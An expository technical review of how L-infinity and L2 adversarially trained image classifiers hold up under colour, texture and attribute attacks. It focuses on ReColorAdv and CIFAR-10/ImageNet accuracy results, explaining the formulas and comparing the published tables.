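# Accuracy of L-infinity and L2 adversarially trained image classifiers under recolouring, texture and attribute attacks

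## What the tests measure: Lp-trained classifiers and accuracy under attack

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, although a person would still describe the picture as before. In the best-studied case, the alteration is a pattern of noise that is usually too faint to notice. Researchers have worked for about a decade on training classifiers to withstand such noise, with considerable but incomplete success.

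Attackers can also shift the colours of a photograph, give a surface a different texture, or put glasses on a face. These changes can be easy to see, and a classifier trained only against noise has had no training against them. Published results differ widely on how much of its robustness carries over, partly because they measure different things.

Most of the experiments use one of two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog and truck. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many hard to tell apart, and classifiers trained on it typically take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

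### The size of a change

A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. Subtracting the original picture from the altered one leaves a list of changes, δ, and a norm boils that list down to a single size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

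$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

"Lp" covers both the L-infinity and L2 norms. The radius is the largest change, measured in the chosen norm, that an attacker may make to a picture, and the threat model is the set of all altered pictures that the attacker may produce from a given one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set its radii at values already common in the literature: 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Some papers, among them *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, write the L2 radius as 128/255, which is nearly the same. These values are still in use; for example, the four ImageNet models at the centre of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*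 (2026) were trained at 4/255.

An L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to eight levels. An L2 radius of 0.5 limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can move a single number across half its range or move every number by about 2.3 levels. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, because moving one number across half its range breaks the L-infinity limit, and moving every number by eight levels gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 radius.

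### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ of a network until the loss L is small on the training pictures. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture x with the loss on the worst altered version of it within the permitted set S:

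$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. In its L-infinity form it runs like this:

1. Add a random change within the radius to the original picture.
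2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction that would raise the loss.
3. Move every number by a fixed small step in that direction.
4. Pull any number that has strayed beyond the radius back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, one round is

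$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues altered the training images with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size 2/255, within a radius of 8/255, and trained the network on the altered images with their correct labels. When they instead used the one-step version of the attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), at the same radius, the network overfitted to that narrow kind of noise and had no resistance to PGD.

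*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives evidence that PGD comes close to the true worst case. When PGD was restarted from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is reassuring about attacks that follow gradients, but it doesn't prove that no worse picture exists, as the paper acknowledges.

Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The same network's accuracy fell as the attacker took more steps, from 56.1% under single-step FGSM to 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

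Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed the other training method that turns up again and again in this literature, TRADES. They split the error under attack into two parts. One is the ordinary error on unaltered pictures. The other, the boundary error, comes from pictures that the network gets right but that lie within the radius of a point where its answer flips. The training objective has a term for each:

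$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and the altered version x′, regardless of the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes this penalty as the largest KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the label probabilities for the two pictures. Training again uses PGD to maximise the difference. PGD must start from a slightly noisy copy because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the original picture.

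The weight 1/λ controls how much accuracy on unaltered pictures is traded for robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, ResNet-18, accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The model they released is larger, a WideResNet-34-10 with 1/λ = 6 and a radius of 0.031, slightly under 8/255. It reached 84.92% on unaltered pictures and 56.61% under twenty-step PGD.

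An Lp-trained model is a classifier trained with either procedure or one of the many methods derived from them. A standard-trained model is trained only on unaltered images.

### AutoAttack, and how old the tested models are

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test pictures that it still classifies correctly after the attack. Ideally, the second figure would count only pictures that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change, but computing that is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues stress that an actual attack therefore gives an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a poor attack can fail on a picture even when the model isn't robust there.

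Their leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, to make scores comparable. The first two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. Each later attack runs on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

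The change of attack lowered the TRADES model's accuracy from 56.61% to 53.08%. Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness, sometimes badly. One RobustBench defence, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under an attack with more restarts and queries.

The table below gives leaderboard scores for the current leaders and some older models in common use. The entries marked "Robustness library" come from a 2019 software package by Engstrom and co-workers, and the Salman model is a 2020 ImageNet classifier. The L2 and ImageNet figures are from the model tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software.

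| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-94-16, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | TRADES (WideResNet-34-10) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| | Robustness library (ResNet-50) | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| | Mądry-style (WideResNet-34-10) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Standard-trained (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Leader (WideResNet-70-16, 2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
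| | Robustness library (ResNet-50) | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Leader (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | Salman (ResNet-50) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| | Robustness library (ResNet-50) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| | Standard-trained (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.0% |

The top of the CIFAR-10 rankings has barely changed recently. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 model as number one, and Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which reviewed all 186 Lp-trained models on the leaderboard, found no CIFAR-10 entry later than 2024. Bunzel ranks a different model first, at 75.28%, but that is its raw AutoAttack score, and a further attack lowered it to 73.10%.

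The TRADES and Mądry-style models are about 20 to 30 points behind the CIFAR-10 leader, and the older ImageNet models trail the ImageNet leader by a similar margin. Croce and colleagues noted in 2020 that people testing a new L-infinity attack usually used the public models of Mądry and Zhang. A poor result for those two models under a recolouring attack therefore applies to an early generation of robust classifiers, and may or may not hold for the current one.

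### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under test, including its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the altered pictures on another model and then uses them on the one under test. Transfer attacks are much weaker, especially when the other model is standard-trained. Zhang and colleagues tested a TRADES model with 1/λ = 1 and a clean accuracy of 88.64%. White-box PGD cut its accuracy to 49.14%. Accuracy was 70.14% when the same attack was optimised on a Mądry-style model, and 87.60%, about one point below clean accuracy, when it was optimised on a standard-trained model. Mądry and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with an accuracy of 50.0% under seven-step white-box PGD and 86.0% when the altered pictures came from a standard-trained copy.

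A high score under transfer, then, is weak evidence of robustness. The attack may simply have been a bad fit for that model.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label chosen in advance. Suppose an attack with the target "frog" is run on 100 correctly classified pictures, and the model then labels 30 as frog, 25 as some other wrong class and 45 correctly. The attack's success rate is 30%, but accuracy under attack is 45%, not 70%. Subtracting a targeted success rate from 100% overstates accuracy whenever the attack causes wrong labels other than the target.

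### Turning success rates into accuracy

Many papers on colour and texture attacks report only a success rate. For an untargeted attack the conversion is easy, provided the paper states which pictures it counted. If the rate covers only pictures that the model classified correctly to begin with, then

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

If a model has a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an attack succeeds on 90.5% of the pictures the model initially classified correctly, its accuracy under attack is 9.5% of 84.9%, or about 8.1% of all test pictures. If the paper had calculated the success rate over all test pictures and counted initial mistakes as successes, the same 90.5% would mean an accuracy under attack of 9.5%.

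That gap is small because the attack is strong. At a success rate of 20%, the two ways of counting would give accuracies of 67.9% and 80%, so a reader who assumed the wrong one would be off by about 12 points.

### Three meanings of "carry-over"

Suppose an Lp-trained model gets 34% accuracy under a recolouring attack. Whether its robustness carried over depends on what we compare the 34% with.

Comparing a model's accuracy under a recolouring attack with that of a standard-trained model under the same attack shows whether the Lp training helped. Dividing that accuracy by the model's own clean accuracy gives the retained share, the part of its normal performance that survives. Comparing it with the same model's accuracy under an Lp attack shows whether recolouring is a harder or easier test than the one the model was trained for.

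These measures can rank models in opposite orders. In an invented example, an Lp-trained model has 85% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under an Lp attack, and a standard-trained model has 95% clean accuracy.

| | Strong recolouring | Mild recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Lp-trained model | 34% | 60% |
| Standard-trained model | 10% | 70% |
| Lp-trained minus standard-trained | +24 points | −10 points |
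| Retained share of the Lp-trained model | 40% | 71% |
| Compared with its 50% under Lp attack | −16 points | +10 points |

Compared with standard training, Lp training clearly raised accuracy under the strong recolouring and lowered it under the mild one. In the other two comparisons, Lp training looks better against the mild recolouring. A paper could therefore truthfully report either column as a good or bad result, depending on the comparison used.

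Something like the mild column also occurs in practice, though without an attacker. In the documentation of their software, Croce and colleagues test four classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog. The standard-trained model gets 74.4% right, and the three L-infinity-trained models get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. They add that adversarial training does help on average across the full set of such corruptions. The 38.8% belongs to the Robustness library model, which gets 49.25% under AutoAttack and about 87% on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy in fog is a bit less than half its clean accuracy and 35.6 percentage points below that of the standard-trained model.

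Each comparison also has its own weakness. An attack strong enough to reduce every model's accuracy to zero hides any benefit of the training. The share of clean accuracy retained under attack makes models with low clean accuracy look better, and Lp training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found an average drop of 7.6 points for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models compared with standard versions of the same or similar architectures. Comparing recolouring with an Lp attack assumes that the two are equally strong, though they have no common unit. The comparison with a standard-trained model is probably the most informative about the benefit of Lp training, but many papers leave that model out.

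### When a recolouring counts as an attack

These tests assume that the altered image keeps its true label. Croce and colleagues define the permitted changes as typically ones that preserve the true label, and the usual radii are small enough to make this a safe assumption. It fails at large radii. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

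Changes of colour, texture and attributes have no such safeguard, since even a recolouring that clearly preserves the correct label can lie far outside the trained radius. A red car painted blue is still a car, but ImageNet has separate classes for the red fox and the Arctic fox, and a red fox turned white is arguably no longer a red fox. Adding stripes to a sorrel horse makes it resemble a zebra, which is another ImageNet class. Adding glasses to a face changes the correct label if the classifier detects glasses, but not if it recognises the person.

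If people would also label an altered image differently, a classifier is right to change its answer, and scoring it against the original label understates its robustness. Experimenters can guard against this by limiting the changes to ones that clearly preserve the label, or by asking people what the altered images show. Without either check, low accuracy could mean that the classifier is fragile or that the attacker has changed the subject of the image.

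## Recolouring through one bounded colour function: ReColorAdv

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) present ReColorAdv, which chooses a single function f that maps each colour to a new one and applies it to the whole image. If f makes one shade of blue slightly greener, every pixel of that shade changes in the same way. Attacks that add pixel noise can instead brighten one blue pixel in a sky and darken an identical one beside it. ReColorAdv cannot do this, but it allows larger changes.

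$$(x_1,\dots,x_n)\to(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n)\qquad\qquad(x_1,\dots,x_n)\to(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

The expression on the left describes noise, with a separate change δ for each pixel. The one on the right describes a recolouring, where each x is the colour of a whole pixel and all pixels share f. Pixels that had the same colour before the attack still do afterwards, so outlines and shading largely survive. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people will therefore overlook larger changes than they would with noise, just as they may not notice that a whole photograph has become a little darker.

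### How the attack finds its function

Nobody can search every possible colour function, so Laidlaw and Feizi define f on a lattice, a regular three-dimensional grid of sample colours. In the RGB (red, green, blue) version, the grid has 25 points along each axis, or 15,625 in total, and the attack chooses a new colour for each one. Most colours in a photograph fall between grid points, so the attack computes f for them by trilinear interpolation, which averages the new colours of the eight surrounding grid points and gives more weight to the nearer ones.

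The attack can shift each channel of a grid colour by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 levels. The same limit holds for colours between grid points, because their shift is a weighted average of eight grid-point shifts that are all within the limit.

ReColorAdv also uses a smoothness penalty, which grows when neighbouring grid colours shift by different amounts or in different directions. An attack that lightens green therefore incurs a smaller penalty if it lightens yellow-green too. The penalty doesn't rule out abrupt jumps between similar colours, and the attack can still make one if it helps fool the classifier enough to outweigh the penalty.

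Together, the attack's goal and the penalty give this problem, which the attack solves within the limit on each channel:

$$\min_f\;\max\Big(Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i,\;0\Big)+\lambda\sum_j\sum_{k\in N(j)}\big\|(f(g_j)-g_j)-(f(g_k)-g_k)\big\|_2$$

Z is the classifier's raw score for a class, calculated on the recoloured picture, and y is the correct class. Each g is a grid colour, N(j) is the set of neighbours of grid colour j, and λ = 0.05 sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is positive while the correct class leads and becomes zero once any other class overtakes it. The attack is therefore untargeted, and it gains nothing by making a mistake more confident. (In the published formula the two scores stand the other way round. Minimising that version would reward correct answers, so it is almost certainly a slip in the notation.)

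The search is a form of projected gradient descent:

1. Recolour the picture with the current f and run the classifier on it.
2. Compute how the objective would change with each of the new grid colours.
3. Move the grid colours a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. Laidlaw and Feizi use Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each number.
4. Cut back any shift that exceeds the limit.
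5. Repeat, and at the end keep the version with the lowest loss.

Laidlaw and Feizi ran the search for 100 iterations when generating training images and 300 when testing a model. The search needs the model's gradients, so these are white-box results.

The RGB grid has 46,875 adjustable numbers, about 15 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values. However, the rule that similar colours must change in similar ways restricts the attack. The restriction is strongest in images with large areas of flat colour and weakest in images where nearly every pixel has its own colour.

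### One pixel from start to finish

If the 25 grid points run evenly from 0 to 1, they are 1/24 apart, and a strong red pixel with the values (0.80, 0.20, 0.15) lies 19.2 steps along the red axis, 4.8 along the green and 3.6 along the blue. Its cube runs from step 19 to step 20 in red. The pixel is nearer to step 19, so the four corners there together carry 80% of the weight, and the four at step 20 carry the other 20%.

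Suppose the attack has raised red by 0.10, the maximum, at the four nearer corners and by 0.08 at the four others. It has also lowered green by 0.04 at all eight corners and left blue alone. The pixel's red value then rises by

$$0.8\times0.10+0.2\times0.08=0.096$$

and the pixel becomes (0.896, 0.16, 0.15). Every other pixel that began as (0.80, 0.20, 0.15) becomes exactly the same new red, wherever it is in the picture. A pixel that began with a red value of 0.81 and the same green and blue ends at about 0.901, so it remains slightly brighter than its neighbour.

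The red value has moved by about 24 levels, three times the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255. If a recolouring moved all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 0.1, the change would have an L2 norm of about 5.5, or 11 times the usual radius of 0.5. Lp training gives no guarantee for changes of this size.

### CIELUV and a discrepancy in its bound

Distances between RGB values correspond poorly to the differences people see, and RGB doesn't separate brightness from colour. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore built a second version of the attack in CIELUV, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. It has one coordinate for brightness (L) and two for colour (U and V). In one example picture, the RGB attack left bright green blotches, while the CIELUV attack produced a more natural result.

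The CIELUV grid has 16 points for brightness and 32 each for U and V. Laidlaw and Feizi kept the brightness axis coarse because, with a finer one, the attack sometimes gave light and dark versions of the same hue quite different colours. For example, it turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

The paper gives two incompatible limits on how far this version may move a colour. Laidlaw and Feizi rescale the coordinates to run from 0 to 1, dividing L by 100 and adding 100 to U and V before dividing each by 200. They limit the change in each rescaled coordinate to 0.06, which corresponds to 6 units of L (0.06 × 100) and 12 units of U or V (0.06 × 200). But they state the limit as 6 in L and 3 in U and V, because people notice changes in colour more easily than changes in brightness. A limit of 3 would require 0.015 on the rescaled axes. If the real limit was 12,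 the attack could change U and V by twice as much as L, the opposite of what they intended. Checking their released code is the only way to tell which limit the experiments used.

Two models can be validly compared under the CIELUV attack either way, since the same limit applied to both. The uncertainty matters more when comparing the CIELUV attack with the RGB one. Laidlaw and Feizi describe the two as similar in total size and attribute the CIELUV attack's greater strength to the colour space, but the two versions may simply permit different amounts of colour change.

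For a standard-trained network, the choice of colour space hardly matters. Laidlaw and Feizi used recolouring to attack a ResNet-32 with 92.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 8.2% in RGB, 4.4% in CIELUV, 2.6% in YPbPr and 2.1% in a variant of HSV. A much simpler attack, which replaced the full colour function with separate curves for red, green and blue, still reduced accuracy to 9.3%.

The attack does not depend on hue either. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 that converts every picture to greyscale before classifying it, so only changes in brightness can affect its output. CIELUV recolouring cut its accuracy from 88.3% on clean pictures to 4.1%. The attack can still lighten the reds and darken the blues in a picture, which changes the contrasts in the greyscale version.

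### Pictures that neither attack can reach alone

An attacker can also recolour a picture and then add noise. Laidlaw and Feizi prove, for a simplified case, that the combination can produce pictures that neither method can produce alone.

Their theorem concerns a greyscale picture with at least two pixels. The noise may change each pixel by up to ε₁. The function may only multiply all brightness values by a common factor between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ > ε₁ > 0. If at least one pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂, the combination can produce some pictures that neither the noise nor the function can produce alone.

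The proof constructs such a picture. Call the bright pixel x₂. Darken the whole picture as far as the function allows, and then brighten only the pixel x₁ by the full amount of noise:

$$\tilde{x}=\big((1-\varepsilon_2)x_1+\varepsilon_1,\;(1-\varepsilon_2)x_2,\;\dots,\;(1-\varepsilon_2)x_n\big)$$

Noise alone can't produce this picture, because x₂ has fallen by ε₂x₂, which is more than ε₁. A common factor can't produce it either, because matching x₂ would require a factor of 1 − ε₂, which would leave x₁ too dark by ε₁.

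For example, let ε₁ be 0.03 and ε₂ be 0.10, so the bright pixel must exceed 0.3. Darkening changes two pixels from 0.50 and 0.80 to 0.45 and 0.72, and the noise then changes them to 0.48 and 0.72. Noise of 0.03 alone can't produce this result, because the second pixel has dropped by 0.08. Scaling both pixels by a common factor can't produce it either, because they have changed by different factors, 0.96 and 0.90.

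Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for sets of pictures, but their proof covers only a single starting picture. The broader statement isn't always true, because the combination could add nothing if the set already contained every possible picture. For an attack on a given photograph, the single-picture version is what matters.

The theorem proves only that the extra pictures exist. Whether classifiers get them wrong is a question for experiments.

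### What happened to the CIFAR-10 classifiers

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked networks with every combination of ReColorAdv, L-infinity noise with a radius of 8/255, and StAdv, which distorts a picture by moving its pixels short distances along a smooth flow field. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for four of their models, in per cent.

| Attack | Standard-trained ResNet-32 | L-infinity-trained ResNet-32 | TRADES WideResNet | ResNet-32 trained on CIELUV recolouring |
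|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 88.7 |
| RGB recolouring | 5.9 | 74.9 | 81.3 | 43.5 |
| CIELUV recolouring | 3.0 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 45.8 |
| L-infinity noise | 0.0 | 30.6 | 53.6 | 5.7 |
| Spatial distortion | 0.9 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 3.6 |
| CIELUV recolouring and noise | 0.0 | 8.9 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

The two ResNet-32s in the first two columns of results are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. L-infinity training, which used neither recolouring attack, raised accuracy from 3.0% to 50.6% under CIELUV recolouring and from 5.9% to 74.9% under RGB recolouring. The adversarially trained network kept 60% of its clean accuracy under the CIELUV attack and 88% under the RGB attack.

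The TRADES model did better still, retaining 70% and 96%. Part of its lead over the L-infinity-trained ResNet-32 may come from its WideResNet architecture, which is far larger. The training also differed. Laidlaw and Feizi took an already trained ResNet-32 and trained it for another 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on batches in which half the pictures were unaltered, whereas the procedure of Mądry and colleagues uses altered pictures throughout. Mixing in unaltered pictures probably helps to explain why the ResNet-32 reached only 30.6% against the noise it had trained on, compared with 53.6% for TRADES. Although the ResNet-32 is a weak example of an Lp-trained model, its robustness still carried over to recolouring.

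Both models were more accurate under CIELUV recolouring than under noise, the TRADES model by 5.6 points and the L-infinity-trained ResNet-32 by 20 points. The strengths of the two attacks have no common unit, so these differences describe only the limits that Laidlaw and Feizi chose.

They cite the 5.7% in the TRADES column as evidence that defences against pixel noise are fragile. That figure is the model's accuracy under recolouring, spatial distortion and noise combined. Recolouring alone leaves accuracy at 59.2% or 81.3%. Spatial distortion does much more damage. Together with noise, it reduces accuracy to 8.6%, and adding recolouring lowers it by only another 2.9 points.

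Combining recolouring with noise is more revealing, because it bears on the theorem. The TRADES model classified 84.4% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Recolouring alone made it misclassify a further 25.2% of all test pictures, and noise alone a further 30.8%. Even if the two attacks had succeeded on entirely different pictures, 28.4% would have withstood both separately, but only 22.0% withstood the combined attack. If all the tests used the same pictures, at least 6.4% withstood each attack separately but not the combination. The extra pictures in the theorem therefore seem to matter in practice.

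Laidlaw and Feizi also used LPIPS to estimate how visible the combined attacks were. LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them, and it tracks human judgements fairly well. Adding one attack to the other raised this distance only slightly and sometimes lowered it. For a given error rate, the least visible attacks combined recolouring with noise.

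### How firm the numbers are

These accuracies are upper bounds, like any score from an actual attack. Laidlaw and Feizi repeated the experiment with 100 rounds of optimisation instead of 300. Under the shorter CIELUV attack, the TRADES model scored 64.8% and the L-infinity-trained ResNet-32 scored 55.4%, about five points more than after 300 rounds. Under recolouring plus noise, the TRADES model scored 29.0% after 100 rounds and 22.0% after 300. More than 300 rounds might well have lowered accuracy further. By contrast, accuracy under RGB recolouring fell only from 81.6% after 100 rounds to 81.3% after 300.

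Sampling may add a smaller uncertainty. The standard-trained ResNet-32 has a clean accuracy of 92.2%, 92.3% or 92.5% in different parts of the paper, and the TRADES model has 84.4% or 84.2%. A fixed network tested on the same pictures would score the same each time, so either the networks or the samples changed a little between tests. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore too small to interpret here.

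Oddly, the ResNet-32 trained on CIELUV recolouring was slightly less accurate under that attack in the table (45.8%) than the one trained on noise (50.6%). The network trained on both did worse still, at 19.5%. Its accuracy under the noise attack also fell from 21.4% at 100 rounds to 7.5% at 300, which means much of its apparent robustness came from attacks that stopped too early.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison with ResNet-50s and found the opposite ranking. The network trained on recolouring scored 65.0%, against 54.5% for the one trained on L-infinity noise. The earlier result was probably due more to the half-clean training, or to the difficulty of generating good recolourings during training, than to any advantage of training on noise.

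### How visible the recolourings are

Laidlaw and Feizi call their recolourings imperceptible. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for a second, then decided whether the two pictures were the same. The pictures came from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet.

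| Attack and limit | Pairs that participants called different |
|---|---|
| Identical pictures | 4.1% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.03 | 14% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.06 (the original limit) | 42% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.12 | 75% |
| L-infinity noise, 4/255 | 11% |
| L-infinity noise, 8/255 | 39% |

At its original limit, the recolouring is often visible and about as noticeable as L-infinity noise at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 comparison between recolouring and noise therefore seems reasonably balanced, although visibility may differ in 32 by 32 pixel images. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues tested their classifiers with recolouring at 0.06 and noise at 4/255. Participants noticed the recolouring nearly four times as often as the noise, even though the researchers present these two limits as similarly perceptible.

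Participants could notice a difference and still see the same object. The study didn't ask them to name what the pictures showed, so it can't directly confirm that the labels remained correct, but with colour shifts this small there is little reason to think otherwise.

### L-infinity against L2 training

The original experiment contains no L2-trained model. Two later papers include one, and their results seem to conflict on whether L2 training protects as well as L-infinity training.

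Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a defence, perceptual adversarial training, and tested Lp-trained models as baselines. On CIFAR-10, a standard-trained ResNet-50 had 0.4% accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 54.5% for an L-infinity-trained one and 53.5% for an L2-trained one. A TRADES model had 60.6%, close to the 59.2% in the original paper. The better of their two perceptually trained networks reached 71.0%.

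*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies how to update a classifier as new attacks appear. It starts from ordinary L-infinity-trained and L2-trained networks. Before any updating, the L2-trained networks did far worse under ReColorAdv than the L-infinity-trained ones.

A large part of the explanation is probably the L2 radius. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models at an L2 radius of 1. They don't list training radii separately, but their L2-trained network has a clean accuracy of 85.0%, well below the 90.8% of the Robustness library's model for a radius of 0.5, which fits a larger training radius. Dai and colleagues used 0.5 for their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. (CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.)

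We can compare an L2 radius with an L-infinity radius by calculating how far each lets an attacker shift every number in the picture by the same amount. An L-infinity radius allows a shift equal to the radius itself, while an L2 radius r allows a shift of r/√n in a picture with n numbers. Recolouring usually changes large parts of a picture, so this even shift is a more natural measure than the largest change to a single pixel.

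The table applies it to both papers. The top two rows give the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, assuming they trained at their test radii. The other four come from Dai and colleagues, who report two sets of CIFAR-10 results. Shifts are in levels out of 255, assuming the usual 224 by 224 pixels for the two ImageNet subsets. Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ReColorAdv.

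| Pictures | Even shift, L-infinity | Even shift, L2 | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 radius 1 | 8 | 4.6 | 86.8%, 54.5% | 85.0%, 53.5% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 radius 4.7 | 4 | 3.1 | 81.7%, 37.5% | 75.3%, 31.2% | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 radius 0.5 | 8 | 2.3 | 85.9%, 62.5% | 91.2%, 44.9% | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 radius 0.5, other results | 8 | 2.3 | 85.5%, 56.3% | 91.1%, 33.7% | 22.6 |
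| CIFAR-100, L2 radius 0.5 | 8 | 2.3 | 61.0%, 33.2% | 67.8%, 22.5% | 10.7 |
| ImageNette, L2 radius 1 | 8 | 0.7 | 82.5%, 71.6% | 90.2%, 49.2% | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, both papers use an L-infinity radius of 8/255, and the L-infinity-trained models score between 54.5% and 62.5%. The L2-trained models score 53.5% at a radius of 1, and 44.9% and 33.7% at a radius of 0.5. At the larger L2 radius, both kinds of training retain the same share of clean accuracy, 63%. At the smaller one, the L2-trained models retain 49% and 37%, compared with 73% and 66% for the corresponding L-infinity-trained models.

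The papers also differ in architecture and attack length. Laidlaw and colleagues used ResNet-50s and ran the attack for 200 rounds, while Dai and colleagues used WideResNets for the CIFAR images and ran only 20. Attack length can't explain the pattern, because a longer attack should lower accuracy, yet the L2-trained model with the larger radius faced the longer attack and did better.

Comparing L2 radii without accounting for image size can be misleading, as results on ImageNette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes, show. The L2 radius there is 1, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment where L2 and L-infinity training gave similar results. But a 224 by 224 pixel picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same radius permits a shift of only two-thirds of an intensity level if every value shifts equally. The L-infinity-trained model could face shifts of eight levels during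 training. It kept 87% of its clean accuracy under recolouring, while the L2-trained model kept 55%.

The norm may still have some effect. On ImageNet-100 the even shifts are fairly close, at 4 levels for L-infinity and 3.1 for L2, yet the L2-trained model is 6.3 points less accurate under ReColorAdv. Part of that gap reflects its lower clean accuracy, but it also retains a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy, 41% against 46%. Because its even shift is smaller, the radius could also account for this difference. A proper test would require training several L2 models that differ only in radius, and neither paper reports ReColorAdv accuracy for such a series.

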